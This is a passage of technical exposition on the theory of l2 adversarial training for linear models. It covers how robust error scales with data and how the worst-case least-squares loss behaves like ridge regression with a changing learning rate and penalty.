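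With more data (larger n/d), w turns towards w*, and the consistent robust error falls faster than the ordinary one. But the consistent error doesn't reach zero at any fixed n/d, because even the best possible estimator stays slightly misaligned with w* when the weights have a continuous distribution. Simulations with 500 features agreed well with the formulas.

### Predicting the learning curve

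Those formulas describe a classifier after training. Sabelli analyses l2 adversarial training itself, with inputs from two Gaussian classes whose noise can differ between directions. Each gradient descent step uses one new example and the exact worst perturbation. Since the method never reuses an example, its progress directly reflects performance on new data.

For logistic regression and least squares, the worst-case loss follows a nearly deterministic curve when the dimension is large. A system of differential equations predicts this curve, and in simulations of both methods, the random variation around it shrank as the dimension grew.

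The most detailed results are for least squares with a single Gaussian class. Apart from constants that do not depend on the dimension, the loss behaves as in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and an l2 penalty that keep changing. A short calculation explains why. Let A be the root-mean-square error of the predictions. For Gaussian errors with mean zero, the average size of an error is √(2/π)A ≈ 0.80A, so the average worst-case squared loss is

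A² + 1.60εA‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂².

Its gradient is the clean gradient multiplied by 1 + 0.80ε‖w‖₂/A, plus the gradient of an l2 penalty with strength ε² + 0.80εA/‖w‖₂. The multiplier and the penalty strength both depend on the ratio ‖w‖₂/A, which Sabelli identifies as the key quantity. With ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.2, reducing A from 1 to 0.1 raises the multiplier from 1.16 to 2.60 and lowers the penalty strength from 0.20 to 0.056.

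The attack therefore makes the learning rate harder to choose. In noiseless ordinary least squares, a small enough constant rate brings the weights steadily closer to the best solution, but Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this under attack. If the ratio converges, the weights converge to the solution of a ridge regression, and a fixed-point equation determines the strength of its penalty.
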